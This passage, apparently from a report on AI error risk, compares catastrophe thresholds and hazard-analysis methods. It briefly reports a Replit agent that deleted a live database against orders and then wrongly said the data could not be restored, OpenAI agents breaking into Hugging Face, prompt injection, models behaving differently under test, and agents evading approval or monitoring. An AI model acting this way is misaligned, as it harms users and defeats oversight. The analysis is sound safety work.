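OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the highest threshold, at "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it wants to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. To decide which abilities to track most closely, it also requires that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A slow harm that people could still reverse does not meet this last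 criterion, however large it is.

OpenAI has a second, lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. An error that killed 500 people would exceed this threshold but not the one in the Preparedness Framework.

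Aviation sets the lowest threshold for calling a failure catastrophic and the strictest requirements for preventing one. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that "would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". The manufacturer must show that such a condition is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it during the total operating life of all airplanes of that type. The condition also "must not result from a single failure". The California and New York laws, by contrast, mainly require developers to publish and report their assessments. New York's original act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley notes that the amendments removed the ban.

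### Error, misuse and misalignment

In misuse, unlike error, the user wants the harm. One possible cause of an error is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Others include missing knowledge and faults in the surrounding software, such as the compiler bug at Anthropic. There is a similar distinction in aviation. A glossary by Bentley (2023), an aviation trainer, defines an error as a wrong action or omission by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and excludes sabotage from its definition of an outside event.

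In practice, error and misuse can overlap. The EU's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", whether or not the user means harm. A nurse who asks a general chatbot for a drug dose has misused it in this sense, even if she only wants the right answer. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that an agent later reads, which is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys and sends the user's files to a stranger, the incident is both an error from the user's point of view and misuse by the attacker.

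Misalignment is hard to distinguish from a simple mistake because both can produce the same behaviour. An agent that deletes files after being told to leave them alone may have lost track of the instruction, or training may have given it a stronger tendency to finish tasks than to obey limits. Asking the agent doesn't reliably show which happened, since a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the computation behind its action. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by defining loss of control by its result, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and listing misalignment as one possible cause. When OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the result was a cyberattack the company had not wanted, whatever the cause, which shows why a definition based on results is useful.

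The distinction between deliberate misuse and accidents still matters for prevention. Checking customers' identities may deter someone who wants to build a weapon, but it won't prevent errors at a hospital where the staff mean well and the software is used to help patients.

### Four hard cases

If hospitals in several cities let the same AI system set drug doses, a mistake about one drug could kill 60 patients over a month before anyone connected the deaths. This would exceed California's threshold, but the system would not have helped to build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, so the case would meet the state's definition of catastrophic only if it counted as one of the listed crimes.

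Murder does not fit an accidental overdose well. It requires a specific intent to kill or a "conscious disregard for life", according to a California appeal court in *People v. McDonald* (2019), as reproduced by the legal research site Alexi. Manslaughter is much closer. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines it as unlawful killing "without malice", which includes doing a lawful but potentially deadly act "without due caution and circumspection". However, SB 53 lists murder but not manslaughter. Assault, which in California means an attempt to injure someone, does not cover this case either. On an ordinary reading, 60 deaths from a wrong dose would therefore not be a catastrophe under SB 53. A lawyer might argue for conscious disregard if the system's records showed that it had calculated the danger and continued, but the law has no rule for establishing a model's state of mind.

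The case has other weaknesses. If a pharmacist approved each dose, the system may have had "meaningful human oversight". The law's definitions don't settle whether deaths in 20 hospitals are one incident or many, and a small specialised model would not be a frontier model. The EU's separate term "serious incident" avoids most of these difficulties, because it covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of one person. The deaths would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", but an aviation engineer would count them as multiple deaths from a single failure.

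The opposite problem arose in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

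The loss in the Replit case was nowhere near $1 billion, but the conduct comes closer to SB 53's definition, since an agent that acts against a direct order has arguably evaded its user's control. The dosing case meets the law's threshold for harm but doesn't involve the listed conduct. A larger version of the Replit case could meet both requirements. If the agent deleted the records of 10,000 businesses that had no usable backup, and each lost a little over $100,000, the damage would exceed $1 billion. A court would then have to decide whether 10,000 deletions were a single incident.

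In another case, two hikers on a summit ask a chatbot for the quickest way down, and it describes a path that does not exist. They follow its directions and fall to their deaths. SB 53's exclusion for information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere would not apply to an invented path. But the case still falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because it involves too few deaths and none of the listed conduct. It could be a "serious incident" under the EU's definition. The death toll is small because few people stand on any one summit at a time. The same kind of mistake on other mountains would kill more hikers, but only one or two in each event.

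A slight bias in advice can do more harm and still go almost unnoticed. If a chatbot leans towards expensive investment funds and costs 200 million people $10 a year each, they lose $2 billion a year, twice California's figure, but no single incident causes the loss and nobody has stolen anything. At that rate the total would take a century to reach $200 billion, and the developer could end the bias by changing the model, so the harm would also fail OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test. Biased medical advice could kill people. If one person in a million among 300 million users put off treatment that would have saved them, 300 people would die, and no doctor could tell which deaths the advice had caused. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits best, because it includes reach and effects on society, but someone would still have to show that the risk was specific to the most capable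 models.

### How a small error becomes a large one

The dosing case began with a kind of mistake people also make. A doctor who writes milligrams instead of micrograms orders a thousand times the intended dose. Usually a pharmacist or nurse notices, and if nobody does, the order harms one patient. Doctors in other hospitals make different mistakes on different days.

Copies of one model can make the same error in many places at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of adopting a deadly dosing rule. If the hospitals choose their rules independently, about one adopts a deadly rule in an average year, and the chance of 50 doing so in the same year is effectively zero. If they all rely on one model with the same chance of going wrong, every hospital gets the deadly rule about once in a thousand years, and none does in the other years. The long-run average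 is still one hospital a year, but only the shared model could realistically harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. In a 2022 proposal for its airliner rules, the FAA defined a single failure to include any set of occurrences that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other", so the shared model's mistake in 1,000 hospitals would count as one failure by that standard.

The death toll from an AI error is roughly the number of deaths per day multiplied by the number of days until somebody stops the system. If an error causes two deaths a day in a hospital network and the network takes a week to find the cause, 14 people die. Anthropic took 43 days to resolve its server faults in 2025. The same delay here would mean 86 deaths, which is above California's threshold.

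An AI with access to other systems can act on its own wrong answers. If a chatbot suggests the wrong dose, a person still has to order the drug, but an agent that can edit prescriptions and control infusion pumps can give the dose itself. How quickly the dose reaches the patient depends partly on coupling, the engineers' term for how directly one step triggers the next. In a tightly coupled hospital, the pump starts within seconds. If the coupling is loose, the order waits for the pharmacy to open, and someone there may question it.

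Some AI errors cannot be undone. Jason Lemkin could restore the database that an AI agent deleted, but a doctor often cannot remove a drug from a patient's blood in time. People also check a system less carefully once they trust it. After an AI has calculated doses correctly for a year, a nurse has little reason to recalculate the next one. Staff at a hospital in Yakima concluded that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had not burned their patient, partly because they had come to trust it in a similar way.

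These conditions reinforce one another, so removing one can keep the harm small. Lemkin's agent was fast and had access to live data, but it deleted only one database, and he could recover it.

### Whether such accidents are normal

In 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, warned that algorithms "may not always work". He wanted systems that would stay safe when their AI components made mistakes. By then, sociologists had been arguing for three decades about whether organisations can keep any dangerous technology safe when parts of it fail.

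Charles Perrow thought that accidents in some systems cannot be prevented entirely. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time, so small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it follows from the structure of the system, even if it happens rarely.

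Perrow argued that adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. Better management may not solve it either. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and rehearsed responses, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could provide both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

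Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with counterexamples. They studied air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations because they did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing. The crew combines central control with local judgement, which Perrow had thought very difficult. Such organisations also train constantly, encourage people to report their own mistakes, and study near misses for signs of more serious problems.

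Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, although a long period without disaster can reflect either good management or good luck. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, later criticised both schools for treating reliability as if it were safety, since a system can be dangerous even when every part does what its designers specified.

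Researchers have applied both theories to AI. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas used Perrow's theory to argue that AI systems can be prone to accidents of this kind. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich drew on the Berkeley research to argue that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organisation, with the software helping to watch for anomalies and near misses.

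AI developers can adopt a carrier crew's habit of reporting mistakes, but they lack its long experience with the same equipment. A crew learns over years how its machines fail, whereas developers often replace a model within months and cannot predict from its weights how the new one will fail. This makes Perrow's warning about unforeseen interactions hard to dismiss. But it doesn't mean society must abandon AI, because many uses don't need tight coupling. A hospital can make every unusual dose wait for a pharmacist, and a software company can test its agent on a copy of the database.

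## Finding out what could go wrong

A hospital will have a pharmacist check unusual doses before they are given only if someone has realised that its AI system might order one. Safety engineers have several methods for identifying such hazards before anyone is harmed, and researchers have begun to try them on AI. The companies that build the models mostly use other methods, which start from what a model can do.

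Suppose a hospital lets an agent change medication orders. The agent reads patients' notes and blood tests, and it can start a drug, stop it or change the dose. Small changes take effect at once, while large ones need a pharmacist's approval first. A nurse then gives the drug. One patient takes a blood thinner, which prevents clots but makes bleeding worse, so the agent has to stop it before his hip operation and restart it afterwards.

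### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst breaks a process into steps and asks how each one could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (*S*), how bad the effect would be; occurrence (*O*), how often the cause is likely to arise; and detection (*D*), how hard the failure is to notice. The product *S* × *O* × *D* is the risk priority number, and the team deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers. The table applies this to the medication agent, with made-up scores.

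| Step | Failure | *S* | *O* | *D* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | Agent misses a recent stomach bleed | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Approve the change | Pharmacist accepts a wrong dose without looking closely | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| Calculate the dose | Agent uses last week's kidney test | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Write the order | Agent changes another patient's order | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

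The first failure is more likely if another AI system writes the notes and leaves out the bleed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 clinician-checked sentences from experiments with AI-written notes. The study found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. The review *Large language models in healthcare* points out that an omission may do as much harm as an invention if the missing fact is a reason not to give a drug.

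*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies FMEA to a clinical process in which AI is one step. A hardware failure gets a priority number of only 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. A lack of robustness, meaning that small differences in the input can change the model's answer, gets 240, largely because it has the worst possible detection score. An earlier version, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), warns that the scores are often subjective, so the priority number can vary widely. For example, if a second analyst gave the missed stomach bleed a detection score of 4, its priority number would fall from 252 to 144.

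Multiplying the scores can also rank a potential catastrophe below a minor problem. A failure that would kill many people but is rare and fairly easy to notice might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a frequent nuisance might score 2 × 8 × 4 = 64. A team worried about catastrophes therefore has to look at severity separately.

The scores can still help a team compare two versions of the same process. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, another review, describes how Kisling and colleagues analysed a tool that plans radiotherapy automatically. When they added automated checks of the plans, the highest and average risk scores both fell. The lower scores mean the analysts expected fewer or milder failures, which is weaker evidence than a fall in actual errors.

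*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to agents by adding failures in planning, action, and communication between agents. But the analyst still looks for something that fails, and so can miss accidents that happen without a failure at any step. Suppose a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys are clearing his blood thinner too slowly, and the agent halves the dose. A doctor sees the same test and, not knowing that the agent has already acted, halves the dose again. Both responded correctly to the test, but the patient now gets a quarter of his original dose and may have a stroke.

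### HAZOP guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. A team of experts takes each part of a process and combines its important properties, such as flow or temperature, with short guide words. Each combination describes a way the process might deviate from its design, and the team asks what could cause the deviation, what harm it could do and how to prevent it.

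| Guide word | Deviation by the medication agent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | Never restarts the blood thinner | Clot after the operation |
| More | Orders ten times the dose | Severe bleeding |
| Late | Stops the drug only on the morning of the operation | Bleeding during surgery |
| As well as | Starts a second blood thinner while the first is still active | Severe bleeding |
| Other than | Changes the order of a patient with the same surname | Wrong treatment for two people |

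The guide words prompt the team to consider things that nobody would think to list as steps. For example, the FMEA table has no row for restarting the drug, because an analyst mapping the preparations for surgery may stop at the operation.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. Combining "no" with "action" led them to consider a vehicle that does nothing while the current pushes it off course. One cause was a loss of data from the camera, and one remedy was a second guidance system that uses sound. They also listed wrong classifications by the model as a possible cause of crashes. Some ways of preventing these errors depend on how developers build and train the model, which the first analysis did not cover, so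 the team ran a second HAZOP on that process and adapted the guide words. "Less", which a chemical engineer might apply to a volume of water, now meant too little data. The team traced low accuracy to people labelling images wrongly and to missing or incomplete data.

HAZOP produces a great many possible deviations. A process with ten parts, five properties and eight guide words has 400, and a hospital has many processes. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this problem and adds that the results depend greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together.

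The method also assumes that trouble starts with a deviation from the design, so the team can overlook a mistake in the design itself. If the hospital tells the agent to follow a dosing rule that is wrong for people with kidney disease, the agent can follow it perfectly and harm every such patient. This gap is serious because Leveson and Turner traced most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements.

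### Fishbone analysis

Fishbone analysis starts from a single event and works backwards. The analyst writes the event at the head of a diagram and draws the categories of possible causes as bones. For a patient who bleeds after receiving two blood thinners, the diagram might include:

- **Records:** one order uses the drug's brand name and the other its chemical name.
- **Tools:** the agent's search returns only orders written on the current ward.
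- **Model:** the agent treats a drug marked "on hold" as one that the patient no longer takes.
- **People:** the pharmacist has 60 changes to approve in an hour.
- **Procedures:** no rule says who checks for duplicates.

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) gives a longer list that an analyst could use as a framework. It sorts 28 causes of unintended AI failures by whether the problem was in the system's input, processing or output, and by whether somebody did something wrong or left something out. In one of its cases, a traffic camera in eastern China reported a driver for holding a phone when he was only scratching his face.

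In another case, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing lorry but did not sound its horn, and the lorry scraped the shuttle. The operator on board could not easily sound the horn either, because company policy was to keep the manual controls locked in a storage compartment. Chanda and Banerjee classify this as a situation that the developers left out of the AI's input. The locked compartment arguably mattered as much, but it fits poorly in a scheme built around the AI's input, processing and output.

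Chanda and Banerjee used fishbone diagrams to explain failures that had already happened. To use one in advance, an analyst must first think of the event, so a team that draws one for bleeding will not find the causes of clots. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the researchers Koessler and Schuett consider the method useful when there is a lot of uncertainty about AI risks but unsuitable when causes feed back on one another, as when competing companies respond to each other's decisions.

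### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25. It treats safety as a matter of control, and asks how people and machines that are each doing their job could still let the system reach a dangerous state. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

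1. List the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a dose that does not suit the patient's current condition.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short.
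4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, then add or change controls.

In the hospital, the diagram would show that the doctor and the agent both control the same order, and that the doctor isn't told what the agent has just done. An analyst would therefore probably find the double reduction that FMEA missed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an unsafe action can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly. The diagram would also include the pharmacist's power to suspend the agent. If the agent writes 40 wrong orders overnight and the warning stays in a queue until eight in the morning, the suspension will work but come too late for some patients.

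In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They found the same kind of delay there. Safety staff may stop the agent only after it has done harm, because the warning arrives late or the decision takes too long. The delay is realistic, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing their agents' work after a session ends.

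Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method for finding trouble in ordinary work. They found that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation together with its code tends to check whether the two match, instead of judging the code independently. They also found that monitoring set up for one model may not work well for its replacement. Testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. They did not use FMEA because it is less suited to hazards that arise from interactions, or HAZOP because it assumes that each part has a clear intended design. They had no data from inside a company and have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice.

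STPA also works for everyday products. Hong and colleagues applied it to an assistant that recommends hiking trails, with a language model suggesting most of the entries. They identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50, including the assistant recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2, but people still have to decide which entries in such a long list matter. Hospital researchers are also trying language models for FMEA. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes FMEA as time-consuming and heavily dependent on experts' experience.

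Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA by applying both to software that generates images from text, at three stages: preparing the training data, combining several models in a product, and use by an artist. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 possible failures, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. The two lists overlapped. With both methods, for instance, the researchers noticed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA led them to consider that the team responsible for ethical requirements might pass those requirements to the product team too late. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

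Hazards in the way people work together are worth finding, at least in hospitals. According to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine found that radiotherapy errors came from workflow and process more often than from equipment and software. This favours STPA, but an analyst can still draw an incomplete diagram. If the diagram leaves out the AI system that writes the notes, nobody will ask what happens when that system omits a stomach bleed. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is.

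None of these methods guarantees a complete list, and two teams may produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues expect this of their own analysis. Potts, Anderson and colleagues note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014) that healthcare studies have found some methods unreliable.

### How AI developers look for hazards

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that the policies lacked a systematic way of identifying risks and generally neither cited nor built on the established literature on risk management. Developers do search for hazards, but with different tools from those in that literature.

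One way to look for risks is to start from a taxonomy, an organised list of known risks such as the AI Risk Repository. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer should leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should record the reason. A taxonomy keeps a team from forgetting risks that others have described, but Koessler and Schuett caution that it can look complete when it isn't. For example, an entry such as "wrong medical advice" would cover the medication agent, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask who restarts the blood thinner.

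Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave badly, can reveal hazards that are not on any list. In open-ended red-teaming, testers don't limit themselves to categories chosen in advance. Testers of the medication agent might give it two patients with the same name, or a laboratory system that keeps returning yesterday's results. Campos and colleagues want outside testers to work alongside the developer's own staff, with enough expertise, time and access to the model, and they want developers to promise not to suppress what outsiders find. Reviewers would then sort the findings by seriousness, perhaps using fishbone diagrams early on, and study the worst in detail.

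Developers also run evaluations, or structured tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as calculating a dose correctly. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do, for example whether it splits a large change into several small ones when the pharmacist is slow to approve it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a test may understate a model's abilities if it allows fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and that small changes in prompt wording can alter the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an agent that always waits for approval in a propensity evaluation may behave differently on the ward.

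Finally, developers can learn from accidents elsewhere. The AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect such cases. Many such databases rely on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may contain the events that attracted the most attention, not the most likely or most harmful ones. For example, if an AI system deletes someone's data and the owner posts about it, the incident will probably be recorded, but an overdose caused by an AI system will not be if doctors mistake it for the patient's illness. Incident databases also cannot include kinds of catastrophe that have never happened.

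### OpenAI's five criteria

A developer cannot study every hazard equally closely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which abilities to track: the risk from an ability should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table applies a plain reading of these criteria to some ordinary errors.

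| Error | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication agent gives one patient a fatal overdose | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Same dosing error kills 60 people in several hospitals | Yes | Partly | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Chatbot invents a mountain path and two hikers die | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Biased advice costs savers $2 billion a year | Yes | With difficulty | No | Arguably | No |

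None of the four meets the severity criterion. The overdose is also not net new, because hospital software could already produce a wrong dose in 2021, the year OpenAI uses for comparison.

The criteria also select abilities to track, even though many errors come from a lack of ability. In April 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage in all three areas. But a more capable medication agent should make fewer dosing mistakes, although the hospital may respond by giving it more authority. Its dosing mistakes would not push it over a capability threshold.

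OpenAI does study some tendencies that could lead to errors. It listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, which means they might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. An agent that found a way around the pharmacist's approval would fall close to the second category. Another policy may also cover a risk outside the framework. For example, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would address that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

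### Capabilities and circumstances

Ziosi and colleagues criticise many developers' safety frameworks for concentrating on what models can do and tend to do, while paying less systematic attention to affordances, meaning what a particular set-up allows a model to do, and to the setting in which people use it. Two hospitals could install the same model, with the same test scores, and face very different risks if one lets it suggest changes to a doctor and the other lets it alter 500 patients' orders overnight. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* similarly argues that showing the AI function to be safe does not fully deal with how clinicians and the AI work together.

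OpenAI says it tracks certain abilities so that it can concentrate on the risks that matter most and prepare for them in advance, and because it has well-developed tests for those abilities. It also improves its models frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that it can repeat each time. OpenAI can run a test of chemical knowledge on every new model, but a study of nurses using the model in one hospital takes much longer, and its results may not apply to another hospital.

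A developer of general-purpose models can't foresee every use, and a hospital using one knows its own wards better than the developer does. This is a good reason to divide the work, with the hospital analysing its procedures and the developer reporting how its model tends to fail. The developer should still study the circumstances it controls, such as the tools it supplies and the permissions it sets by default. When a company uses its own agents internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it is both developer and deployer and has to do both parts of the analysis itself.

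### Starting before the final training run

Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run. The developer would work out step by step how the planned model could cause harm, then decide how much risk to accept and which test results would require stronger safeguards. It would also use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, to predict which safeguards it will need. Once the model exists, the developer would only have to run the chosen tests and use open-ended red-teaming to look for anything it had missed. The main advantage is that safety work then causes less delay when the model is ready.

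Much of the analysis of the medication agent could happen this early. The double reduction and the forgotten restart come from how the hospital divides the work, so analysts could find them without seeing the model. But they could not predict that a particular model would misread "on hold", just as OpenAI did not foresee the goblins.

An early analysis can also go out of date. Campos and colleagues give the example of a developer that considers only what a model learns about biological weapons in training. If a later model can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the developer has to revise its analysis. The hospital would have to do the same if it let the agent control infusion pumps.

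## Estimating how often a rare error will happen

The likelihood scores for the medication agent's hazards were guesses on a scale from 1 to 10. For a common error, testers can replace the guess with a measured rate. If the agent misses a recent stomach bleed in 40 of 1,000 test cases, the rate is about 4%. Catastrophic errors should be much rarer, so a test will often find none.

### The rule of three

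Suppose the agent handles *n* independent test cases and makes no dangerous error. If the true probability of such an error in one case is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

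*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test of *n* trials produces no failures, statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be far lower than 3/*n*, or zero.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Errors a day at the upper bound, with a billion requests a day |
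|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A million tests without a failure therefore can't rule out 3,000 dangerous errors a day if the model gets a billion requests a day. That volume is realistic, since people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). One failure in the test raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*. If the developer then retrains the model to fix that failure, it has to start the count again, because the new model may behave differently on cases that the old one handled well.

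The rule applies to hours as well as requests. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy roughly 340,000 years, or 1,000 copies running at once roughly 340 years.

The cases must also be independent. If testers run each of 1,000 patient records 1,000 times, they have a million results but only 1,000 patients. The upper bound on the error rate for a new patient is then closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in a million.

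### Why testing alone was not enough for ordinary software

Two papers published in 1993 set out this problem for software. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is over a million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure, and they could rarely afford to test more than ten.

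AI developers have an advantage in testing because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But a person or another program must also judge each answer. Butler and Finelli observed that checking a program's output often takes much longer than producing it. A doctor, for example, needs much longer to review a proposed drug change than a model needs to generate it.

Engineers had hoped to avoid these long tests by using the record of past repairs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failures as programmers remove its bugs, then extends the curve to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd bug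 alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair leaves behind faults that are harder to find and contribute less to the total number of failures. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command-and-control system, the accumulated testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

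A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini could see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

They concluded that nobody could demonstrate extremely high reliability in a system that depends on complex software, and that engineers had to plan accordingly. They suggested that building a function in hardware might at least limit its complexity, though it would mean giving up some features. They considered it questionable to use software's flexibility to add features where safety was at stake. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

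Modest reliability is sometimes enough. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately reliable robot could still reduce the risk to patients. By the same reasoning, a hospital could compare its medication agent with the staff who now do the work. That comparison would cover ordinary mistakes, but it would be little help in estimating the risk of one error that reaches many hospitals at once.

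### What self-driving cars can count

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

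Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven a large part of that distance with paying passengers. Its published record to September 2025 covers 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimates for human drivers in the same cities. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over those miles, so the record is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

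The comparison is possible because the cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen and mapped, a mile is a sensible unit of exposure, serious crashes are hard to overlook, and there are decades of statistics on human drivers. A general-purpose chatbot has no unit like a mile, since one request may be for a joke and the next for a drug dose. A wrong dose is also easier to overlook than a crash.

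### Forecasting from the most worrying test results

A test result usually records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that request will show the unwanted behaviour. Two requests whose probabilities differ by nine in ten thousand can look identical in a single test. The highest probabilities across thousands of requests show how close the model is to failing.

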